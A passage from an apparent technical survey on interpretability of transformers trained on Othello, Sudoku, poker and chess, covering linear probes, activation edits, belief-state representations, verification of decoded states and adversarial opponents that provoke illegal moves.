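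The 2024 group guessed from their partial traces that Othello-GPT is a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of independent rules that are each right most of the time in a small region of the board. They could not rule out that the network also uses a compact algorithm.

One reply is that an exact algorithm can be built from local rules. A circuit that adds two numbers in a fixed number of steps consists of simple logic gates, none of which performs addition alone. The gates look unrelated when examined one at a time, yet the circuit is always right. Othello's legality rule can be implemented the same way, by testing all 1,036 patterns at once and allowing a move if any of its patterns is present. A network with a neuron that perfectly detects each pattern would implement the rule exactly, and this is a sensible design for a machine that must work in parallel.

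I find no fault with this as a point about algorithms in general, but it doesn't make the network's version exact.

The rule for A4 makes errors on its own, so the board is correct only if later layers correct every error. Seven cases in which they did so are not enough to show that they always do. The network's output also contains errors. Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58.

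There is also evidence of a more systematic mechanism for flips. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) analyses the network with rules that apply when a certain number of "mine" discs lie in a given direction before a "yours" disc. This is the game's condition for a flip, and it is much stricter than the rule for A4. Singh and colleagues describe the circuits Maar found as global circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move, and acknowledge that their own trees do not capture these circuits.

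Nanda and colleagues had already found that a linear probe can identify the discs flipped by the latest move, with an F1 of up to 0.97. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for one such disc cut the average number of errors, scored against the board without that flip, from 1.686 to 0.486. Wong's probes could also read the previous board almost as accurately as the current one. The probes read the previous board, the flips and the current board at a single position in a single run, so the network may work out all three side by side from the move list rather than use a transition rule that applies the flips to the previous board. The depth limit rules out a chain in which each finished board produces the next.

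Cao and colleagues examined whether changes in activations between moves reflect the game's rules. They measured the distance between the sixth-layer vectors at consecutive moves, and compared the four steps from a given move onwards with the four before it. A random illegal move scored higher than a random legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Using a sparse autoencoder, which represents each vector with a few active features, raised this to about 75%. The activations therefore carry some information about whether a move is legal, but the scores for legal and illegal moves overlap heavily, and the researchers left causal tests for later.

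### One board code, several games

Even if we could read the board perfectly, we would not know how it changes. *MetaOthello* demonstrates this with networks trained on mixtures of games. Chawla, Hall and Lovato defined a game by a starting board, a validation rule V that gives the legal moves on each board, and an update rule U that gives the board after each move. They varied these parts and trained eight-layer networks on equal numbers of games from two variants.

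To compare how the networks encode the board, the researchers trained a separate probe for each variant and measured the cosine similarity between the probes' vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then rotated one set of vectors to fit the other as closely as possible and measured again. Even random vectors reach a similarity of about 0.68 after such a rotation.

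| Variant | What differs from Othello | Similarity to Othello's probe | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoMidFlip | Only the two outermost trapped discs in a line flip | About 0.95 in early and late layers | Slightly higher |
| DelFlank | Different start; moves need only touch a disc of the player's own; trapped discs disappear | About 0.67 | Above 0.90 in most layers |
| Iago | Same rules, scrambled move tokens | About 0.03 | 0.98 |

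Edits gave a similar result for the variants with different rules. Vectors from one variant's probe changed the predictions in another variant's games nearly as well as vectors from the matching probe. The network evidently represents the board in much the same way in both games.

Suppose a player holds C2 and E1, the opponent holds B1, C1 and D1, and C3 is empty. The player then moves to A1. In Othello, B1, C1 and D1 all flip. In NoMidFlip, B1 and D1 flip but C1 stays with the opponent, who can now play C3 because that traps C2 between C3 and C1. In Othello, this line does not make C3 legal, because C1 has flipped. The same board, labels and move therefore lead to different legal moves in the two games.

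The standard edit cannot distinguish these games. Researchers change the board and check which moves the network then predicts. This tests V, which is the same in both games, but does not apply U to the edited board.

The mixed network tracks which game it is in through a small circuit that runs from the MLP of the fourth layer to one attention head and the MLP of the fifth. Chawla and colleagues steered this circuit at positions where no move had yet revealed the game, then measured how the network split probability between moves legal only in Othello and moves legal only in NoMidFlip. Othello's share rose from 0.48 to 0.68 when they steered towards Othello and fell to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip. Adding a NoMidFlip signal at the fifth layer also changed the predicted moves but barely affected the decoded NoMidFlip board. A decoded board is an incomplete state for this network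 because the predictions also depend on the game signal.

This dependence is easy to miss in an average. Removing the circuit slightly reduced the total probability on legal moves, from 0.999 to 0.964, but raised the probability on moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.0001 to 0.0115.

### What an analyst would have to supply

Othello-GPT has one exact transition rule, which is to add a move to the list and run the network again. The state for this rule is the whole move history, or equivalently the vectors that the layers have computed for it. With eight layers, 59 positions and 512 numbers per vector, the state contains about 240,000 numbers by the end of a game. This state is complete, but using it does not make the analyst's problem any smaller.

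To use the decoded board instead, the analyst has to bring the update rule from outside. The obvious source is the Othello rulebook. Write D(h) for the board decoded after history h, and ha for that history followed by move a. The rulebook's update U describes the decoded states only if

$$D(ha) = U(D(h), a)$$

for every legal history and move in the scope of the claim. A decoder that was always right would satisfy this automatically, but one with a small error rate will sometimes break it. The analyst would need either a proof that the equation holds or a proven limit on the errors, so that the model could include every board the decoder might return. Collecting transitions from recorded games supplies neither.

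Such a proof would cover only the decoded boards. Proving a claim about the network's moves would also require a rule that maps boards to predictions and an account of anything else that affects those predictions, such as the late-game shortcuts or, in a mixed network, the signal for which game is being played.

One could test transitions directly by editing the network's board after move 20, adding move 21, and comparing the next decoded board with the board U produces from the edited one. The published experiments edit the board but check only the prediction of a single move. If a network rebuilds the board from the move list, there is little reason to expect the edit to survive the next move, because the list still records the original game.

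## Sudoku and poker: states that are not one value per square

Even with mine/yours labels, the Othello board is a list with one value per square. Similar lists match a network's encoding less closely in Sudoku and poker. A Sudoku grid is fully visible, but a network trained on Sudoku encodes it by row, column and box. In poker, some cards are hidden, so the state has to cover many possible deals at once.

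### A solver that guesses and retracts

A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits, the clues, already in place. In a solution, each digit from 1 to 9 appears exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box, 27 units in all. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it does not already appear in that cell's row, column or box.

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on records of a program solving 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each record lists the clues, then the program's moves. The program first fills every cell that has only one candidate (a naked single). Next it looks for digits that can go in only one cell of a row, column or box. If neither rule applies, it writes a "push" marker and guesses. When a guess leads to a contradiction, it writes a "pop" marker, undoes everything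 since the push and tries another digit.

On 150,000 held-out puzzles, the network got 98.4% of cells and 97.5% of whole grids right. In the grids with errors, nearly two-thirds of the cells were wrong on average.

### Facts about rows, not cells

Kniazev and Fijalkow first trained a probe for each cell to read its digit just after the last clue. These probes were right about 80% of the time at best. They then trained 243 yes-or-no probes, one for each pair of unit and digit, such as whether row 4 contains a 7. These probes reached 100% accuracy in the middle layers.

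The second kind of fact can be available without the first. Suppose one grid has 5s at row 1, column 1 and at row 2, column 4, and another has them at row 1, column 4 and at row 2, column 1. In both grids the 5s occupy rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 4, and the first two boxes. All 27 facts about the digit 5 are the same for both grids, so they don't determine which cells hold the 5s.

Candidates, on the other hand, are easy to derive. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell exactly when none of the cell's three units contains it. The number of units containing the digit is a sum, and a linear probe can test whether that sum is below one half. Probes for candidates also reached 100% in the middle layers, and their weight vectors fit this explanation. If each weight vector were the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one per unit, then the weight vectors for two cells would have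 a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells shared one unit and 2/3 if they shared two. For probes of the same digit, the measured averages were about 0.33 and 0.65.

### How the network uses these facts

To test whether the network relies on the unit facts, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited its activations in 300 positions where it was about to place a digit. They copied in values from a run in which the digit had just been placed, so that the digit already seemed present in the cell's row, column and box. At the most sensitive layer, the average score for the placement fell from 16.8 to −7.9, and the network's first choice changed in more than 99% of cases.

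The edit is less precise than the ones in Othello. At that layer, the new first choice was a legal placement on the original grid in only 73% of cases. Filling a cell only removes options elsewhere, so a placement that was illegal on the original grid is also illegal on the edited one. The other 27% may include markers such as "push", which are not placements.

Attention heads in the middle layers help apply the rules. Many concentrate on one box, or on three neighbouring rows or columns, and lower the scores of digits already present there. One head covers rows 7 to 9. Replacing its output with an average raised the scores of illegal placements in those rows by 1.69 and lowered those in a comparison region by 0.22.

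The last MLP layer has 91 neurons that each fire when one particular cell is a naked single, meaning it has only one candidate digit left. Every cell has one or two of these neurons. A firing neuron raises the scores of all nine digits in its cell by about 3, which makes the model more likely to fill that cell next, while earlier layers determine the digit. Those layers had already ranked the correct digit first in 98.77% of naked singles, and an equal boost to all nine digits cannot correct the rest. On 1,000 grids with two naked singles, holding the neurons for the cell about to be filled at their average value cut the probability of that placement by 0.59 and slightly raised the score of the other naked single. This account does not explain the model's other deductions or its guesses.

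### What the grid leaves out

The 243 facts are not a complete state. In the example with the 5s, row 1, column 4 is empty on the first grid and full on the second, so a 7 might be legal there on the first grid but cannot be on the second. Another 81 facts, recording which cells are full, would complete the state. A placement is then legal if its cell is empty and its three unit facts are false. Making the placement sets those three facts to true and marks the cell as full.

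Backtracking requires the state to hold still more information. Suppose two records reach the same grid, but the program placed a certain 9 before its guess in one record and after it in the other. A pop leaves the 9 in place in the first record and removes it in the second. A complete state for these records therefore needs a saved grid for every open guess and the digits already tried there, but the probes cover only the current grid.

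The decoder's thresholds also need recalibrating as the Sudoku grid fills. When Kniazev and Fijalkow kept the thresholds from the start of the solution, the share of exactly correct answers fell towards zero. The scores of true and false facts remained almost perfectly separable, so the information was still there, but the early thresholds no longer decoded it correctly.

### Poker and the hidden cards

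In Texas Hold'em poker, each player receives two private cards, up to five shared cards appear on the table, and the players bet in rounds. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style network on text records of more than two million computer-generated six-player hands. The records listed the cards and bets, and the network learned to restore items that the researchers had removed.

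The researchers trained probes to identify the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pair, which follows directly from that player's cards and the shared ones. A linear probe identified it about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. Straights, flushes and other rare hands appeared too seldom to test properly. The researchers then hid everyone's private cards except player one's and trained a nonlinear probe to predict that player's chance of winning. Its predictions correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, which means they account for about 35% of the variation in those estimates.

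This is weak evidence that the network represents the opponents' cards, because the chance of winning is a single number that depends heavily on player one's own cards. Kamel and colleagues did not probe for any opponent's cards or compare their probes with probes of an untrained network, the control that made the nonlinear Othello probe convincing. They mention editing activations as part of their programme but report no edits, so we don't know whether the network uses either quantity.

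*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) reports a causal test on existing language models playing a simpler poker game, in which each player holds one private card. A linear probe predicted an opponent's card better than the models did when asked. The researchers then shifted the activations towards a stronger opposing card and checked whether the betting moved towards how the model bets when the opponent really holds such a card. For one model, gpt-oss-20B, it did so in only about half of the trials, no better than chance.

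### Probabilities as a state

Take a deck of just a jack, a queen and a king. A player holding the queen knows that the opponent has the jack or the king, with probability ½ each. Suppose this opponent always bets with the king and bets one time in three with the jack. After a bet, the probability of the king is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 1}{\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13} = \frac34.$$

Such a set of probabilities is a belief state, a distribution over the hidden states the world could be in, given everything observed so far. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the general rule for updating it. Let η be a row of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and let each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ be the probability of moving from one hidden state to another while producing the item x. After x, the new belief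 is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The new belief depends only on the old belief and x, and it fixes the probability of every possible continuation. The belief is therefore a complete state for prediction. In Othello it puts all its probability on one board, so the board can serve as the state.

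In hold'em, before any shared cards appear, player one faces about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ possible combinations of the five opponents' cards. The hidden state also includes the simulated players' seven randomly set traits, such as how often they bluff. The network's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so it could only keep a compressed version of a full belief over these states.

A model can predict the next item well without keeping the full belief at every step. In one of Shai and colleagues' examples, a sequence repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit, and the observer starts at an unknown point. After "01", the next item must be the random bit. After "10", it is either the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, and the observer can't tell which. In both cases, the next item is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the next two items can't be "01" after "01", because a 0 always follows the random bit, while after "10" they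 are "01" with probability ½.

To test whether networks keep such distinctions, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on processes with three to five hidden states. With three states, a belief is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs in their main example form a fractal. A linear map from the residual stream reproduced this fractal. In another process, many different beliefs imply the same next-bit probabilities. There, distances between the network's representations correlated much more closely with distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) than with distances between next-bit probabilities (R² = 0.31). The researchers could read these beliefs accurately only by combining all the layers.

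### Editing beliefs

The 2024 experiments did not include edits or test directly whether the networks update beliefs by the formula. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports edits to beliefs in six open language models that read long sequences from 40 hidden processes. At the best layers, linear probes recovered the beliefs with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing the belief at the last ten positions moved the next prediction towards the one implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. It is still unresolved whether the information in a belief beyond the next-item probabilities affects later predictions.

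The experiment closest to a game is in *Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), which trained a transformer on two simple agents responding to each other. Replacing the transformer's belief about one agent closed about 98% of the gap between its unedited prediction and the intended one. Such edits did not work well for some other processes.

The signal is weaker in natural-looking text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write while a hidden variable influenced its word choice. The variable had eight values arranged in a ring and could move only to a neighbouring value. In a second network trained on this text, the best probe reached an R² of 0.49. In a control network trained on text in which the variable could jump to any other value, the figure was 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore seems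 to come from recognising the variable's current influence on word choice rather than from learning how the variable moves.

A network may also divide a belief differently from the formula. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five small processes into one stream of symbols. Tracking every combination of their hidden states takes 242 numbers. Tracking each process separately takes only ten, two per process, and loses no information if the processes are independent. The network's activations varied mainly in about 11 dimensions. When the researchers added noise that made the beliefs about the processes correlated, networks still learned the ten-number version first, which discards the correlations. With enough noise, they added dimensions later in training.

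### The cost for a checker

Because probabilities vary continuously, a model with beliefs as states can have infinitely many states. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) studies whether an agent acting on partial observations has any strategy that reaches a bad state with more than a given probability. With no limit on the number of steps, this problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it in every case. If the system can never return to an earlier state, the number of reachable beliefs is finite but may be exponentially large.

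Their method keeps a finite set of beliefs and treats any other belief as a mixture of nearby ones. Suppose the set contains b₁, which is certain of state s, and b₂, which gives s and another state probability ½ each. A belief b that gives s probability ⅔ is one-third b₁ and two-thirds b₂. If V is the highest probability of reaching a bad state from a given belief, then

$$V(b) \leq \tfrac13 V(b_1) + \tfrac23 V(b_2).$$

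The right side is the most a strategy could achieve if someone revealed which of the two beliefs applied, and extra information can't lower that maximum. The finite model can therefore give false alarms but no false guarantees, and adding beliefs tightens the bound.

Some questions don't depend on the exact probabilities. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) looks for strategies that reach a goal with probability 1 and never enter a bad state. This requires only the set of hidden states with probability above zero. The model is then finite, but n hidden states can give up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, which is more than 10¹⁵ for n = 50.

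Both methods calculate beliefs exactly from a known system. A belief decoded from a network is approximate. A high R² means the error is small on average, but it can still be large in some cases. If the decoder assigns zero probability to a possible state, the check can produce a false guarantee. An analyst who groups decoded beliefs into a finite model would have to bound both the decoding error and the grouping error, and show that both bounds hold throughout a run.

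## Chess: a board recovered from written game records

Chess players, unlike poker players, see the whole board, but the pieces on it don't alone determine which moves are legal, because some rules depend on earlier moves. Chess networks also tend to learn from games between people, whose moves depend on their skill.

*Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) describes an early test that used only such a network's outputs. The test gives the network the opening moves of a game and then one more square, such as f1, where White has a bishop. The network has to predict where that piece goes. Bishops move diagonally, so if it predicts g1, it may not be treating the piece as a bishop. If it predicts g2, it may not be accounting for the white pawn there. Tests like this can expose errors, but they don't locate the board inside the network.

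### Learning chess one character at a time

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The games were written in standard notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", which names each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. The smaller network had 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger had 16 layers and 50 million. Both predicted the text one character at a time, so a move such as Nf3 (knight to f3) took three predictions.

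The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, they scored 46% and 64%. Memorisation can't explain these results, because all 100 games in a random sample differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

For each square, Karvonen trained a linear probe with 13 classes, one for empty and one for each of the six kinds of piece on either side. The labels were relative, as in Othello, with separate probes for White's turns and Black's. On 10,000 new games, the best probes classified 99.1% of squares correctly in the smaller network and 99.6% in the larger one, compared with about 75% in untrained networks.

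A probe can score 75% even if the network doesn't track the game, because many squares are empty and many pieces have yet to move. A character's position in the text also indicates how far the game has gone. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) therefore left out empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares. On this harder test, a probe of a trained eight-layer chess network had an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for a probe of an untrained one.

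The larger network's score per square matches that of the Othello probe, so its whole-board accuracy could fall anywhere in the same wide range. For the smaller network, 99.1% means an average of 0.58 wrong squares per board. If no board had more than one wrong square, about 42% of boards would be entirely correct.

Accuracy peaked at the sixth of eight layers in the smaller network, but the larger one reached a similar level only at its twelfth. Karvonen found this odd, because one might expect a network to work out the board as early as it can and use the remaining layers to choose a move. Neither network has enough layers to update the board move by move through a whole game. Mei's *Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* proposes a different algorithm for how such a network computes the board.

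### Deleting a piece from the internal board

Karvonen tested whether the networks use the internal board by deleting pieces from it. For example, when the network is about to move the white pawn on c2, subtracting a multiple of the probe's "my pawn" vector for c2 at several layers should remove that pawn from the internal board, much as in the Othello edits. The written game is left unchanged. Karvonen then samples five moves from the network's output probabilities, and a chess program checks whether they would be legal with the pawn gone.

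The table gives the share of legal moves over 5,000 positions.

| Network | Edit | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | None | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers | Piece deleted | 81.8% | 90.4% |
| 16 layers | None | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers | Piece deleted | 85.4% | 92.0% |

Without the edit, most of the sampled moves are illegal on the changed board, typically because the network moves the missing piece. Discouraging moves of that piece could explain only part of the edit's effect, because the edited networks also made moves that are legal only if its square is empty. In the larger network, 92.0% of moves were legal on the changed board and 85.4% on the real one, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the changed board. For the smaller network, the figure is at least 8.6%. One such move sends the queen to the square that the pawn had occupied.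 Unedited, the networks made almost no moves that were illegal on the real board, so the edit must have made them treat the square as empty.

This is a looser test than the one for Othello, which compared the network's top predictions with the full set of legal moves. Five sampled moves can all be legal and still leave out many other legal moves. Karvonen also tested only deleting pieces, not adding them or changing their type.

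The remaining illegal-move rate of 8% to 10% is much higher than the original error rate. In the larger network, the edit raised the rate from 0.1% on the real board to 8.0% on the intended one. Some of these errors may come from damage to other squares. In the c2 pawn example, the edit removed the decoded pawn but also made the other pawns less distinct.

In a program with one variable per square, setting c2 to empty would leave the other 63 variables unchanged. A checker relies on this independence when it applies a rule that changes only the squares involved in a move. The chess edits do not show that the network represents the squares independently, even though a separate probe can read each one.

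The strength of the edit also matters, and as with the thresholds in Sudoku, one fixed setting does not suit the whole game. When Karvonen searched for a suitable strength at each position, about 98% of the resulting moves were legal. Because the search chose the strength by checking whether those moves were legal, this figure estimates the best possible result, not what a method could achieve without that check. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength should fall exponentially as the input gets longer.

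Edits to a single layer of the smaller network worked best at the fifth layer, where 85.5% of moves were legal on the changed board. At the eighth and last layer, the figure was 42.5%, hardly better than with no edit. A board read from the last layer may therefore come too late to affect the move. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) read boards from the last layer of their own chess networks and found that these boards had little causal role in most of the networks.

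### The strength of the players

Knowing how good the players are helps predict the next move in a human game, because a strong player will usually avoid a blunder that a beginner might make in the same position. Karvonen trained the model on game records that contained only moves, but Lichess also publishes the players' Elo ratings, a standard measure of chess strength. Karvonen could therefore train a probe on the model's activations from turns 25 to 35 to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050.

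The probe was right 90.5% of the time in the larger network and 88.6% in the smaller one, compared with about 70% in untrained networks. Its accuracy was highest at the last layer. Karvonen suggests that the networks compute the board and possible moves in parallel with an estimate of skill, and that this estimate then influences the choice of move in the final layers.

The edits support the second half of this suggestion. Karvonen averaged the activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones, and used the difference as a skill vector. Subtracting a multiple of this vector cut the larger network's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%, while adding it raised the score only slightly, to 72.3%. Adding the vector helped much more in games that began with 20 random moves, raising the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games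 as played by weak players, so the network probably played badly because it was predicting the moves of weak players.

The decoded board alone therefore does not determine the network's predictions, which was also true of the Othello network trained on two games. Two games can reach the same position, with the same legal moves, after strong play in one and weak play in the other. To be sound, a model without the skill estimate would have to include every move the network might choose at any estimated strength.

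A later experiment separates the two more clearly by giving the network the board and the ratings directly. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a network trained to predict the moves of players at a stated rating. The study selected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and plays the best move at high ones. The network's accuracy on these positions rose from 14.4% for ratings below 1200 to 89.4% for ratings of 1800 to 1999. The accuracy of probes for 172 facts about the position, such as threats to particular pieces, stayed close to 96%.

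At low ratings, the network still contained information that could have been used to choose better moves. When Jiao and colleagues retrained only the final layer, with a separate version for each kind of fact, accuracy at ratings below 1200 reached 82.8%. The rating seems to change how the network uses information about the position much more than what information it contains.

### The same pieces, different legal moves

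The squares also don't fully describe the state of the game, regardless of who is playing. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook and the rook moves to the king's other side. A player may castle only if neither piece has moved before, which can't always be determined from the squares.

After 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Bc5, White may castle. Suppose both kings move forward and back instead: 4.Ke2 Ke7 5.Ke1 Ke8. All 32 pieces are now on the same squares as after move 3, and it is again White's turn, but White may no longer castle.

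A perfect 13-class probe gives identical answers for both positions. A checker that uses only those answers must treat castling the same way in both. Allowing it would give a false guarantee after move 5, when the checker would accept an illegal castling move by the network, and forbidding it would produce a false alarm after move 3. The checker also needs the castling rights, which are four yes-or-no facts: kingside and queenside for each player.

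*Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026) describes a chess position with 75 labels, 64 of them for squares. The other 11 cover the side to move, castling rights, en passant and two move counters. En passant is a pawn capture allowed only on the move right after an opposing pawn advances two squares and lands beside the capturing pawn. One counter records the moves since the last capture or pawn move, because a player can claim a draw when that count reaches 50 moves by each side. The other gives the current move number, which does not affect how the game may continue.

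Even these labels leave out earlier positions, which matter because a player can claim a draw when the same position occurs for the third time. For this rule, a complete state needs the positions since the last capture or pawn move, because earlier ones cannot recur. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network that receives only the current position and found that opponents could easily draw against it by repetition.

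Some of the additional information can be read from a network trained on written game records. Karvonen and colleagues tested linear probes for it after the sixth layer.

| Part of the state | F1 in the trained network | F1 in an untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Right of the player to move to castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| En passant capture available | 0.96 | 0.00 |

The en passant result is more informative than the castling result. An untrained network does well on castling rights because they tend to disappear as the game goes on, and because castling leaves a distinctive "O-O" in the text. The trained network did better, but an average over human games barely tests the case where a king moves and then returns to its starting square, which is rare. A direct test would compare pairs of games like the one above. Karvonen and colleagues did not edit the castling rights to see whether the network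 uses them, and they did not probe for the move counters or for repetition.

Some errors in these labels matter more than others. An error in castling rights changes which continuations are legal, while a wrong move number has no effect on them. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) therefore scores a reconstructed position by the continuations it allows, which is close to testing whether the state is complete.

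### Looking for the board without labels

All these probes require the analyst to know which state variables to look for. In a less familiar domain, the analyst might have to discover them from the activations. Sparse autoencoders are often used for this because they learn their features without labels. Karvonen and colleagues used chess and Othello, where the state is known, to measure how much of it the features recover.

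The researchers trained more than 500 autoencoders for each board game. On 1,000 games, they looked for features that were at least 95% precise for some fact, such as a knight on f3. A feature that responded to a configuration of pieces could count for several facts. They then reconstructed the boards of 1,000 other games by marking a fact as true whenever one of its features was active.

The best autoencoder achieved an F1 of 0.85 for chess and 0.95 for Othello, compared with 0.98 and 0.99 for linear probes. Autoencoders for untrained networks scored below 0.1, so the features reflect what the networks learned. But single features rarely correspond to single squares. When Karvonen and colleagues took the best single feature for each chess fact, the average F1 was only 0.48.

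Linear probes also work better than autoencoders for editing the board state. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar judged edits by the probability that the edited network gave to legal moves. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, and those based on autoencoders 41%. For chess, at least, knowing the variables in advance gives much better access to the state than discovering them with autoencoders.

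Davis and colleagues also report that the activations satisfy the Markov property of chess, meaning that the current state contains everything about the game so far that matters for what follows. They take this as support for applying the same edit whenever the same board arises. In the castling example, however, a network that represented the two positions identically would lose information it needs.

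### Beyond human games

Karvonen measured the probes' accuracy on human games, which cover a small part of what the rules allow. Walker and Lyons tested how much this matters by training networks to output all 75 labels after every move. Because these networks were trained on the state directly, a poor result could not be due to a probe added later.

The models were a transformer and three recurrent designs, all trained on 10 million human games. At the largest size, about 35 to 43 million parameters, every design got the entire state right after at least 99.95% of moves in new human games. On random legal games cut to the same lengths, the figures ranged from 96.6% to 99.0%. Every move in the random games also occurs somewhere in the training data, but the positions in which those moves appeared were different.

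At full length, the random games averaged about 328 single moves, compared with 69 for the human games. On these longer games, the share of fully correct states fell to between 61% and 81%, depending on the design. The best network tracked 10.8% of them correctly from start to finish, down from 99.8% of the human games.

Karvonen's networks are also limited to 1,023 characters of input, enough for about 92 turns. In longer games, the earliest moves drop out of the input. The networks can still make legal moves, but they receive the same input for two games that differ only in the missing moves, even if a king moved in one and not in the other.

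## Chess: searching for legal games that make the model err

A network that makes legal moves 99.8% of the time in ordinary games may still often make illegal moves in unusual ones. Testing it on more human games would not reveal this, because people rarely play such games. Balogh and Jelasity therefore built opponents that make only legal moves but choose them to lead a chess network into an illegal reply. They call the method adversarial sequence generation.

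### What the claim requires

Write W(h) for the set of legal moves after history h, and m(h) for the move the network chooses. The network follows the rules if

$$m(h) \in W(h) \quad \text{for every legal history } h \text{ with } W(h) \neq \varnothing.$$

The second condition excludes finished games, which have no legal next move. In the main experiments, m(h) is the network's top-ranked choice. The network does not have to allow every legal move. Balogh and Jelasity chose this weaker requirement partly because of a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can learn the full set of valid sequences from examples alone, even for languages a finite automaton can describe.

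The claim covers every legal history, so a single one that the model answers with an illegal move refutes it. Passing tests cannot prove the claim, because they reach only a tiny share of these histories. There are about 69 trillion ways to play just the first ten moves, counting White's and Black's moves separately. At best, passed tests support a statistical bound on the error rate.

Ordinary tests already refute the claim for every network in this study, since even the best makes about one illegal move in 5,000. The search shows how easily an opponent can cause such errors.

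### Twenty-four networks

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Each model has 12 layers, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and 86 million parameters. Three datasets contain 500,000, 2 million and 10 million random legal games, respectively. The others contain 500,000 high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, 8 million games that Stockfish played as White against engines of varying strength, and 16 million human games from Lichess. No game is longer than 150 single moves.

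The networks represent a move as a starting square and a destination, such as e2e4, plus a letter if a pawn is promoted. The standard objective is to predict the next square or promotion letter. The second objective instead trains the network to give equal probability to every square with a movable piece, and then to every square the chosen piece can reach. These targets can teach a network the difference between an illegal move and a bad one, which records of good games can't do because they contain few of either. The other two objectives add a linear board probe to each of the first two and train it jointly with the network, so the network is also trained to make the board readable.

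On new games from the same source, the networks trained on the 500,000-game datasets made legal moves 94.65% to 96.71% of the time. Those trained on the largest random dataset, the Stockfish games or the Lichess games reached 99.75% to 99.98%.

### Five opponents

The opponent plays White and the network plays Black. Each test has 1,000 games, which start from different ten-move openings from the network's training data. The opponent succeeds if the network makes an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that is not over.

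The strongest opponent, the Illegal Move Oracle, has access to the network's probabilities. After history h, it plays

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in W(h)} \; \max_{b \notin W(ha)} M(b \mid ha),$$

where M(b | ha) is the probability that the network gives to reply b after White's move a. For each legal move, the program sets aside the network's legal replies and notes the highest probability among the illegal ones. If three possible moves give 1%, 4% and 12%, it plays the third. The network may still prefer a legal reply, in which case the program searches again on its next turn. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, this took about 29 seconds per game, compared with roughly one second for opponents that run the network once per move.

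The other four opponents use simpler rules. One plays random legal moves. Another plays the legal move that the network ranks highest, and a third, borrowed from Vafa and colleagues, plays the one it ranks lowest. The last plays the legal move that makes the probe's decoded board most wrong.

The table shows how often each opponent succeeded against two networks trained with the standard objective.

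| White's choice of move | 10 million random games | Lichess games | Lichess games, after 60 random opening moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| Network's most likely | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |
| Network's least likely | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Most misleading for the probe | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Best chance of an illegal reply | 97.2% | 38–39% | 86.4% |

In ordinary games, the first of these networks makes an illegal move 0.14% of the time. Its games against the strongest opponent lasted an average of 51.5 single moves after the opening, and it made about 26 of those moves. It failed in 97.2% of these games, but at its ordinary error rate it would have failed in about 4%.

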